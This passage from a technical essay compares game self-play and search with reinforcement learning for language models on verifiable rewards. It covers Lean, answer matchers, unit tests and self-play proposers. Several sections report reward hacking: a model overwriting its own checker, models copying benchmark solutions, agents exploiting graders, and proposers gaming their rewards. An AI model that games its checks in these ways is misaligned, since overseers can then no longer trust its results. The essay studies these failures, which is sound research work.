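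So the evidence from formal proof counts against one part of his position, the claim that only a separate search can supply deliberation, but not against the need for an outside verifier. Lean performs the function in the second row of the earlier table, where a chain of thought is weakest, and the model seems able to handle the others.

### Where explicit search still earns its place

Among provers, Harmonic's Aristotle is the best counterexample to the idea that long reasoning replaces tree search. It drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas, and translates them into Lean. It then searches for proofs of the lemmas with Monte Carlo tree search, using a large language model as both policy and value function. Much as in AlphaProof Nexus, tree search fills in the details of a plan made by long reasoning. Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International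 Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal level.

Aristotle shows that tree search and language models can work well together, but it doesn't show that the search was necessary, because Gemini reached the same level that year in ordinary language. A test like the one with AlphaProof Nexus would also be hard to run fairly on Aristotle. Harmonic trained its model to guide this search, so the model might do badly in a plain loop for reasons unrelated to the value of search.

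In games, the older method of combining self-play in training with search during play still works very well. Stratego is a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. This makes it much harder to search than Go, because a player doesn't know the true position. Earlier Stratego programs cost far more to train and still fell short of the best human players. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues used self-play and search to reach a clearly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars.

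Search matters much more in Stratego than in Lean, perhaps because a Stratego player can't take back a move. The opponent will exploit a bad move, so the player needs to discover the mistake before making it. In Lean, a model can try a tactic, read the error message and undo it as often as its budget allows, and failed attempts don't invalidate the final proof. Trial and error therefore replaces much of the lookahead that Stratego requires.

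If that is right, explicit search should be most useful to AI agents whose actions are hard or impossible to reverse, provided they have an accurate simulator to search with. A program that checks a chess move has such a simulator, but one that recommends surgery doesn't. This is a problem for Graepel's proposal as well as for language models.

### Search as a teacher

These comparisons all concern search while a system works on a problem. AlphaGo Zero also used search to train its policy, but h1 provides little evidence about that use because Moalla and colleagues changed only the harness around finished models.

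Ordinary training on verifiable rewards teaches a model something about searching. If a chain of thought tries one method, abandons it and succeeds with another, the reward makes the whole sequence more likely, including the decision to change course, so the model can learn to backtrack. But AlphaGo Zero's search gave the policy a better target at each step, which a single score for a whole answer can't do.

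The two direct attempts to recover that advantage had opposite results. DeepSeek couldn't make repeated training on search results work in ordinary language, while AlphaProof improved for weeks by learning from the proofs its searches had found in Lean. The systems differed in many ways, but Lean's exact feedback on every step plausibly explains the different results. Even if AlphaProof's value function misjudged which goals were promising, Lean would still reject every false proof before it reached the training data.

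## Can a checker of answers do what the rules of a game do?

Most training on verifiable rewards uses weaker checkers than Lean, and these only approximate what developers want. A programmer, for example, wants software that works, and passing a set of tests is only evidence that it does. The rules of Go, by contrast, define winning, so a program cannot be scored as the winner without having won.

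### Exact rewards and imperfect play

A program with an exact reward still has to work out which moves earned it. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested how well AlphaZero's method does this in Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can compute the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses.

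After training, the program played 60 games against itself in Connect Four and 60 on each of two Chomp boards, one 9 by 10 squares and the other 10 by 11. It made at least one mistake in every game. In Connect Four, 78.5 percent of its moves were among those the solver rated best. In Chomp, its opening move was wrong every time, and it found a winning move in only 60.9 percent of the positions that had one on the smaller board and 47.4 percent on the larger.

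On square Chomp boards, the program made no such mistakes in the sample games that Kong and colleagues examined. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a comparable rule for rectangular boards in general, so the program may have succeeded only where there was an easy pattern to learn.

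One problem is that the result of a game can be misleading about the positions along the way. The player to move went on to win from 14.4 percent of the Connect Four positions that the solver judged lost for that player, because the opponent made mistakes too. AlphaZero trains its value function on results like these, so it learns to rate some lost positions as wins.

Kong and colleagues also trained a version that learned from the solver's best moves as well as from its own games. It played all 60 games perfectly on the larger Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the smaller one, but it still played no perfect games of Connect Four. They ran each setting only three times and didn't test whether more search would have helped, so the cause of the failures remains uncertain, though it can't have been the scoring, which was exact throughout. With a checker as good as the rules of Go, a model would never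 earn a reward for failing, but it might still not learn to succeed every time.

### Answer matching

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one.

The simplest checker is an answer matcher. It finds the final answer in the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a stored answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains that matchers depend on large sets of hand-written rules about which answers are equivalent, and that they are poor at handling differences in units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

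Matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers that matchers accepted were right, but the matchers rejected between 7 and 14 percent of right answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected between 42 and 65 percent of right answers. In another of the studies, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were right.

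Many of these mistakes are trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, then ran four widely used matchers on them. The matchers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. With the default settings of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, so a model could lose the reward for a correct answer because it ended with a period. Real models don't produce all of these variants equally often, so the rates in training will differ.

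Xin also traced a false positive to a matcher that ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000, presumably to allow for rounding. Once the right answer reached 10,000, the matcher accepted any answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It would therefore reward a common mistake in counting problems.

A matcher also can't tell whether a right answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

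### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A good program has to work on every input its users might give it, but a test suite can try only some of them. Unit tests are therefore more likely than answer matchers to accept a wrong solution.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The solutions came from the 30 highest-ranked coding agents, and all had passed the benchmark's own tests. Almost 20 percent failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place.

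One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. A correct solution has to convert any other kind of password, such as a number, into text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 solutions passed without converting anything.

Tests for programming contests do better, because the people who write them expect wrong solutions and try to catch them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 bug fixes that had passed the tests for contest problems in LiveCodeBench but differed from the reference solution. Only 4 (1.85 percent) were wrong. The paper also cites a rate of 6.5 percent in a sample of 101 programs written from scratch.

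Unit tests also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the problems that the company's models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the task description, while others barely check the requested feature. The cause is much the same in both benchmarks. Developers on real projects wrote the tests to check one particular change and had no reason to consider other ways of making it.

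Adding more tests doesn't always help, because the new tests may reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught wrong programs but also failed correct ones, which ran out of time or received inputs that the problem had ruled out. The developers had to set a limit on how many correct programs the tests could reject. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests for another benchmark, MBPP, but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too specific, but some of the solutions they rejected may also have been correct.

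All these figures come from public benchmarks. AI companies don't publish error rates for the tests they train on, and those rates may be higher or lower.

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training models to find counterexamples in algebra and number theory, using a separate checking program for each theorem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs. One of the researchers then judged 177 of the trained models' answers by hand, including 101 that the programs had accepted, and traced no mistake to a faulty program. With a sample this small, up to about 3 percent of accepted answers could still be wrong, but the programs come much closer to the reliability of a game's rules than an ordinary test suite does.

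### Lean and the translation of the problem

Lean is the strongest of these checkers. Its kernel, a small program that verifies each step, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Because Lean allows no gaps, it rejects many arguments that a mathematician would accept, but a model can then fill in the missing steps.

The software around the kernel has had faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that could make an unfinished proof look complete. At least three proofs that DeepSeek had credited to its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. As an extra precaution with h1, Moalla and colleagues compiled the original statement where the model could not reach it, compiled the submitted proof separately, and compared the two before running the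 proof through the kernel again.

The remaining problem is mostly one of translation. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the original problem meant. Ordinary notation can also have an unexpected meaning in Lean. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because no natural number is negative. The rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* equals *a* is then false when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, since the left side equals 3.

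Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of which may be harmless. In 398 cases, though, the checks proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. Other statements had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a prover could "solve" them in a line or two. Faulty statements can therefore make a prover's score too high or too low.

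Current models still make many such mistakes when they translate research mathematics. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates claims into Lean and reviews their meaning. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all the system's statements compiled, meaning Lean found no errors of form, but only about 57 to 62 percent were faithful to the original claim. The general coding agents tested for comparison produced faithful statements much less often.

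h1 ran into the same difficulty when Moalla and colleagues gave it research conjectures written in Lean. For several of them, it produced a short disproof that exposed a mistake in the translation. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces, which asks, roughly, whether every such space with the same overall shape as a sphere really is a sphere. The translation left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Without it, the statement also covered some strange spaces that mathematicians don't count as manifolds, and some of these were counterexamples. The disproof was valid but had no bearing on the actual conjecture.

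The other mistakes were also ordinary. One statement required a single number where the answer should have depended on *N*. Another concerned the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, but it allowed negative areas and triangles that used the same point twice. In some statements, the model supplied the answer and could choose one that made the claim trivially true. Moalla and colleagues didn't count such results as solutions. They also repaired some statements, including two of the eight that h1 later proved.

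Lean checks proofs of formal statements exactly, much as the rules of a game determine who won. It can do this even when a statement mistranslates the original problem, so mistranslations did little harm to AlphaProof's training. But a formal statement usually stands for a problem in ordinary language, while a Go position doesn't need to represent anything outside the game. A person or another model has to check that the statement matches the problem, and neither can do so exactly.

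### Why small error rates matter on hard problems

Suppose a checker accepts 2 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of right ones. If a model gets a share *p* of its attempts right, the share of its rewards that it earns honestly is

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

For 10,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts that are right | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Rewards earned honestly |
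|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | about 200 | 5% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. On harder problems, the model gives more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so a larger share of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. These are also the problems a model can learn the most from.

GRPO gives each of these mistakes a lot of weight. If only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size. For a model that is right 1 percent of the time, about two in three of these lone rewarded answers would be wrong.

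The same calculation applies to the benchmark results. Yu and colleagues found that almost 20 percent of passing solutions were wrong, but those solutions came from some of the best agents available. With the same tests, the share would probably be higher for a weaker agent, or for the same agents on harder tasks. The 99 percent figure for answer matchers has the same limitation.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

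A model that earns two-thirds of its rewards by mistake may still improve. In the example, a right answer has a 95 percent chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 2 percent chance. If the false positives fall at random, they reward many unrelated mistakes a little, while the right method earns a reward almost every time. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors scale down the training signal by a factor of

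J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Here J is 0.93, so learning should be only slightly slower. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it trains the model toward wrong answers.

Now suppose that the 2 percent comes from a single trick, which the model uses in 2 percent of its wrong attempts and the checker always accepts. The error rate is the same, but each use of the trick is slightly more likely to earn a reward than a right answer is. If the model solves half of its problems, right answers are 50 times as common as the trick, so training will at first mostly reinforce them. If it solves 1 percent, the trick is twice as common as a right answer, and training will favor the trick from the start.

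Experiments support this distinction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. When it accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

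Random errors did much less damage. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Qwen models are weak evidence, since a related one improved on the same test even with random rewards, and a Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30 percent of the questions. Still, the result differs greatly from that of the "python" experiment.

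Some natural errors are also hard to exploit. Training on MBPP's weak tests raised a model's reward without changing its accuracy on new problems, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps. A model has to stumble on a loophole before training can reinforce it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward, which is a sensible assumption for someone designing a checker but too strong as a prediction.

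False negatives, where a checker rejects a correct answer, are usually less dangerous than false positives, but they still do some harm. Correcting a matcher's wrongful rejections during training raised one model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. Models can also learn to avoid being wrongly rejected. When researchers made a checker reject correct answers written in English, the model started answering in Chinese.

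### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Reward hacking means earning the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Coding agents have more opportunities for it than models that only write answers, because they can read files, run commands and sometimes change the tests. A Go program, by contrast, can't edit the rules or look up the winning moves.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the solution to a SWE-Bench Pro task from the project's history. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped the benchmark from its coding index for this reason. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests and copied solutions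 could each explain some of those passes.

Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 benchmark of agents using tools, in which 13 leading models exploited the grading program in 0 to 22.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. The benchmark was designed to measure such behavior, so these rates don't describe everyday work. Closing loopholes in the graders cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents still completed as many tasks.

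The results are worse when a model can overwrite its own checker during training. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, tried to do this early on, failed, and went back to ordinary attempts at the programming problems. Later it succeeded, and by the end it was hacking the reward in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems. A return to hacking was most likely when rewards for real solutions were scarce, which is consistent with the calculation for hard problems.

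The researchers then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward for attempts that showed it strongly. Hacking fell, though only to 24.9 percent of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0 percent.

Models can also learn reward hacking from examples. Before starting reinforcement learning, researchers trained six models on worked solutions, only 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. Two of the six were hacking within 100 steps. Removing such examples beforehand prevented this.

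Repairing the checker is often cheaper than correcting the model. An automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. For MBPP, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives expected in training. Occasional access to a perfect checker has limited benefit. In the arithmetic experiments, researchers had to use one at every second training step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

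The evidence on defenses is limited. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defense against repeatable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. None trained agents on long tasks, where a model has the most freedom to interfere with its checker. Error rates may also change during training. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a model that judged answers without a reference solution correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one.

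## What replaces the opponent as a source of new problems?

Even with a perfect checker, a model needs practice problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. In Go, self-play supplied them, but most training on verifiable rewards uses a fixed collection that people wrote or gathered. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to replace that collection with problems that models write themselves.

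### What an equal opponent supplies

When two copies of a beginner play Go, both play badly, but one of them still wins, so even the first games carry some information about which moves are better. But a beginner at mathematics who attempts olympiad problems may fail all of them. Self-play also gets harder at the right pace, because the opponent improves whenever the player does.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on simple games by having it play against itself. At step 16 of training, the model won 52.3 percent of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. At step 384, it was much stronger but still won only 50.9 percent, because the earlier version had improved too. Another copy trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and went from winning no games at step 16 to winning 62.5 percent at step 384. Its scores on reasoning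 tests levelled off, apparently because it had found tricks that worked against that one opponent.

A fixed set of problems has the same drawback as a fixed opponent. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the share of GRPO's groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers, and so teach it something, is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Solve rate | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
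|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% |

An equal opponent keeps a player winning about half the time. With a fixed set of problems, the model eventually solves the easier ones so reliably that it learns nothing more from them, while it may never solve the hardest ones more than rarely. Sampling 64 answers to each problem instead of 8 helps, but takes eight times the compute. At a 2 percent solve rate, it raises the share of groups with both right and wrong answers from 15 to 73 percent. At a 0.1 percent solve rate, the share is still only about 6 percent.

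AI companies can also buy more problems. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that major labs have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, which are interactive tasks with a built-in checker. But a purchased collection doesn't adapt to the model either, so the model will eventually exhaust it.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

The usual substitute for an opponent is a proposer, a model that sets problems for a solver. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both roles, and all the problems concern short computer programs. Suppose that a program doubles every number in a list and then removes any result above 10. Given the list 3, 4, 7, it returns 6, 8. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

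- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Here 3, 4 would do as well as 3, 4, 7, because the checker runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. The checker then tries it on examples that the solver hasn't seen.

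The proposer doesn't have to supply the answers to its own problems, since running the program produces them. The system discards programs that crash or that give different results when it runs them twice.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate *s* over several attempts. It is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − *s* otherwise. The proposer gets 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that it completes four times. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest rewards for tasks that the solver rarely completes.

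Training began with only one supplied example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then improved its average on three coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 percent. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-made mathematics problems.

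These results don't show that the proposer learned to set better problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a re-run with a control in which only the solver earned rewards, while the same model kept writing tasks.

| Average score | Before training | Solver rewarded only | Both roles rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 46.6% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics | 40.5% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

Rewarding the proposer, which writes the practice tasks, added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The control was a single run, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, most of the improvement came from practice on self-written tasks, whether or not the model had learned to write good ones. In Go, the opponent's improvement matters far more, because a player that always faced a beginner would soon stop learning.

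R-Zero, also from 2025, does without a program that knows the answer. It uses two models with the same starting weights, and Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, describe its loop:

1. The proposer writes a mathematics question, and the solver answers it several times, for example ten.
2. The system finds the most common answer and the share *a* of attempts that agree with it. If *a* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the proposer earns whichever is smaller, *a* or 1 − *a*. Otherwise it earns nothing. Five matching answers out of ten therefore earn 0.5, seven earn 0.3 and nine earn 0. The system also subtracts a penalty for questions with similar wording.
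3. The proposer then writes a large set of questions. The solver trains on those of suitable difficulty, with the most common answer standing in for the correct one.

If six of the ten attempts make the same mistake, the majority answer is wrong and the solver trains towards it. Disagreement among attempts also doesn't reliably show that a question is difficult, because a solver will give inconsistent answers to a question that makes no sense.

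Dineen and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds with one change, which was to reward the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six mathematics tests rose from 30.1 to 38.3 percent. The 8-billion-parameter version's average rose only from 38.9 to 39.4 percent.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Both systems reward a proposer mainly for writing difficult problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails in long training runs because the proposer learns to write needlessly complicated problems that don't help the solver. Its method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives the proposer a goal and a critic.

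The purpose is to help solve 3,323 particular problems in Lean. Most were ordinary mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that a program translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed those that existing provers solved easily and those that appeared to be false. They then measured how many of the rest a system could prove with enough training.

Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, take different roles:

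- The proposer, which they call the Conjecturer, reads a problem that the solver hasn't yet solved and writes a simpler statement that should help with it.
- The solver makes eight attempts at every target problem and every new statement. Lean checks the proofs.
- The Guide compares each new statement with its target and grades it for relevance and clarity. Its weights stay the same throughout.

The proposer's reward is the product of two scores,

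R = R_solve × R_guide

The first is 0 if the solver never proves the statement, or if the statement is among the easiest 30 percent in that round. Otherwise it is 1 − *s*, as in Absolute Zero. For the second, the Guide gives up to 5 points for relevance, rates the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes whether any assumption is redundant. Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

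but never below 0, and always 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose that the solver proves a statement in two attempts out of eight, and that the Guide rates it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with nothing redundant. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, and the highest possible is 7. Multiplying the scores means that a hard but irrelevant statement earns little, and so does a relevant one that the solver finds trivial.

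The solver learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems it solves in at most half of its attempts. Bailey and colleagues chose this rule after it did best among three ways of training on the target problems alone. They also use it as their baseline for plain reinforcement learning.

The self-play system ran for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments of this kind. A curve fitted to the cumulative share of problems solved levels off at an estimated 67.1 percent, which is 7 percent above the estimated ceiling for plain reinforcement learning. Self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It eventually solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that plain reinforcement learning had left unsolved after 4 million attempts. This comparison somewhat favors self-play, because self-play made about 8 million attempts and the list includes only problems that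 plain reinforcement learning failed to solve.

The 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover at pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The small model had roughly 1,600 attempts at each problem, with training in between. But it also solved more than it did by sampling large numbers of proofs without training, so the extra attempts can't be the whole explanation.

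There is also some evidence that the new statements helped the solver with their target problems. For the last 300 problems it solved, the solver had more and more usable practice statements for each problem as it came closer to solving it. A solver that was improving at everything might produce the same pattern, so the experiments that remove one part of the system are better evidence.

### How the proposer goes wrong

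Without the Guide, the solver proved fewer of the target problems, although training looked healthy for a long time. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to produce many more statements that the solver could learn from, but the statements had become bizarre. More than 80 percent had disjunctive conclusions, which have the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the target problems. The conclusions had also grown to nearly ten times the usual length.

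A proposer can make a simple fact harder to prove by joining it to unrelated alternatives with "or". The statement remains provable, because a proof has to establish only one of the alternatives. But the solver sometimes pursues the wrong one and fails, and the proposer is rewarded for that difficulty. For a target problem about the sides of a triangle, the proposer with a Guide wrote a version that assumed an order for their lengths, which was useful because a proof of the original has to consider such cases. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted series of alternatives.

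This is reward hacking by the proposer. Lean can't prevent it because Lean only checks whether the solver has proved a statement, not whether the statement was worth proving.

Three other variants show what else the proposer needs:

- **No target problem.** Bailey and colleagues asked the proposer for any interesting theorem and rewarded it only for difficulty. It wrote plenty of hard, provable statements, but the solver did no better on the targets than with plain reinforcement learning.
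- **No learning.** They kept the proposer's weights fixed, much as AlphaProof did when it generated variants of olympiad problems. This beat plain reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered what such a proposer could offer, and the supply of useful statements shrank.
- **A different method for training the solver.** They used CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The solver's answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it solved most statements either every time or never. The proposer then earned almost nothing and couldn't learn.

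The fixed proposer, which couldn't adapt as the solver improved, did worse than the one that learned without a Guide, even though the latter's problems were degenerating into nonsense.

The Guide made a modest contribution, raising the estimated ceiling from 65.5 to 67.1 percent. Removing the last 30 percent of the data moved the estimate for the full system by as much, although the system with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The Guide also depends on human judgment. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's statements and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found. Those instructions now give a score of zero to any conclusion with several unrelated alternatives, so it isn't surprising that such conclusions stayed rare. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns too.

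### Why an opponent needs no guide

Dineen and colleagues trace the collapse to a difference between games and language. A Go player can create a hard position for an opponent only by playing good legal moves, so the skill that makes the opponent difficult is also the skill that training is meant to produce. A proposer writing questions, by contrast, can reuse any template that reliably confuses the solver about half the time, without understanding why it is hard. Noam Brown's example of multiplying two 30-digit numbers illustrates the same weakness.

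Their experiments support this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter proposers scored 38.4 and 38.8 percent on mathematics after training, compared with 38.9 before. They had learned to set questions that earned the reward but were no better at mathematics. A Go program, by contrast, can't become a tougher opponent without becoming a better player. Nearly all the narrowing in the questions happened between the first and second rounds, and the standard measures of repeated wording didn't detect it.

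Dineen and colleagues constrained the proposer by blocking a random part of its vocabulary for each batch of questions, except the tokens needed for formatting, so that it couldn't settle on fixed phrases. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver's average rose from 39.4 to 43.8 percent. The smaller model gained one point when they blocked 15 percent and lost almost two when they blocked 25. This constraint is a crude substitute for the rules of Go, but the result suggests that the proposer's problem was partly a lack of variety.

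Another approach rewards variety in subject matter. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) divided mathematics into 128 groups of similar problems and gave the proposer extra reward for questions in neglected groups. The solver then scored about four points higher than R-Zero's on each of two mathematics tests. However, the groups came from a collection of about 12,500 existing problems, so people had already chosen the range of topics.

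Many remedies draw on human material more directly. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop. These show the proposer what a good question looks like and also help train the solver. SPICE (2025) takes its questions and reference answers from documents. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) instead describes a system that records why the solver keeps making mistakes and asks for new questions about those causes.

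For practical tasks, developers can specify more of the problem in advance. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose and call software tools. Each request to the proposer sets the subject area, the type of conversation, the number of tools available and the number of calls in the answer. The reward for difficulty is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time. Averaged over several tests, the trained model scored 92.5 percent higher than the base model and beat models trained on human-made examples.

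*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. A commercial optimization program computes the right answer. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems whose constraints depend on one another, which worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate. Acikgoz and colleagues found that separate weights for the two roles were essential, but Jiang and colleagues consider shared weights an advantage because writing a valid optimization problem and solving one require much the same knowledge.

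### Rewarding problems for what they teach

A success rate measures difficulty, but the designers want problems that improve the solver. SOAR, a system from 2026, measures that improvement directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a set of proposed problems, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for any improvement. This takes a lot of computation. In the re-implementation that *CompassPlay* reports, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours.

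CompassPlay estimates the same benefit with less computation. It calculates the direction in which training on a proposed problem would push the solver's weights, then compares it with the direction for a set of reference problems. If the two are close, training on the new problem should also help with the reference problems. A full run of 200 steps took 95 hours. With 32 human-made mathematics problems as the reference, CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics.

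In Lean, the new reward led to a new form of reward hacking. The researchers tested CompassPlay on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 problems. The reference for each new statement was a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proposer was shown that theorem. The proposer learned to copy it, because the statement that best matches a theorem's training effect is the theorem itself. By round 75, 96 percent of the proposer's usable statements were near copies, many with only the variable names changed. With the plain reward for difficulty, the figure had fallen below 1 percent by round 40. Multiplying the new reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The corrected method matched the difficulty reward's results with 40 percent less processor time, though each method was run only once.

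In SPADE, which shares many authors with SPIRAL, a proposer writes a complete environment as a program, including what happens after each action and how to score the result. One example is a word-guessing game that reports after each guess which letters were right. The proposer also writes a hint, and the solver tries the task with and without it. The proposer's reward is the difference between the two scores. If the solver completes a task 80 percent of the time with the hint and 30 percent without it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible task, because the hint doesn't help, and for an easy one, because the solver doesn't need it.

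A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE averaged 5.3 points higher across eight tests than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. Liu and colleagues found that the method worked best when the proposer could also draw on documents and a record of its earlier environments. But the proposer also writes the scoring code, so SPADE depends on checks that the model itself has produced, with all the weaknesses of test suites.

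*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that help to improve themselves. It finds that the demonstrated improvement was stronger where the check was stronger, with formal proof the strongest check and a model's evaluation of its own output the weakest. The experiments on proposers suggest that a strong check is necessary but doesn't determine which problems the proposer should generate. In the more successful systems, people guided the proposer with target problems, reference problems, documents or a rubric.

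### Language models that play real games

SPIRAL avoids the difficulty by giving the language model an actual opponent. This is the most literal return of self-play among these methods. One model plays both sides of three small games, with instructions that tell it which side it is on:

- **Tic-tac-toe.**
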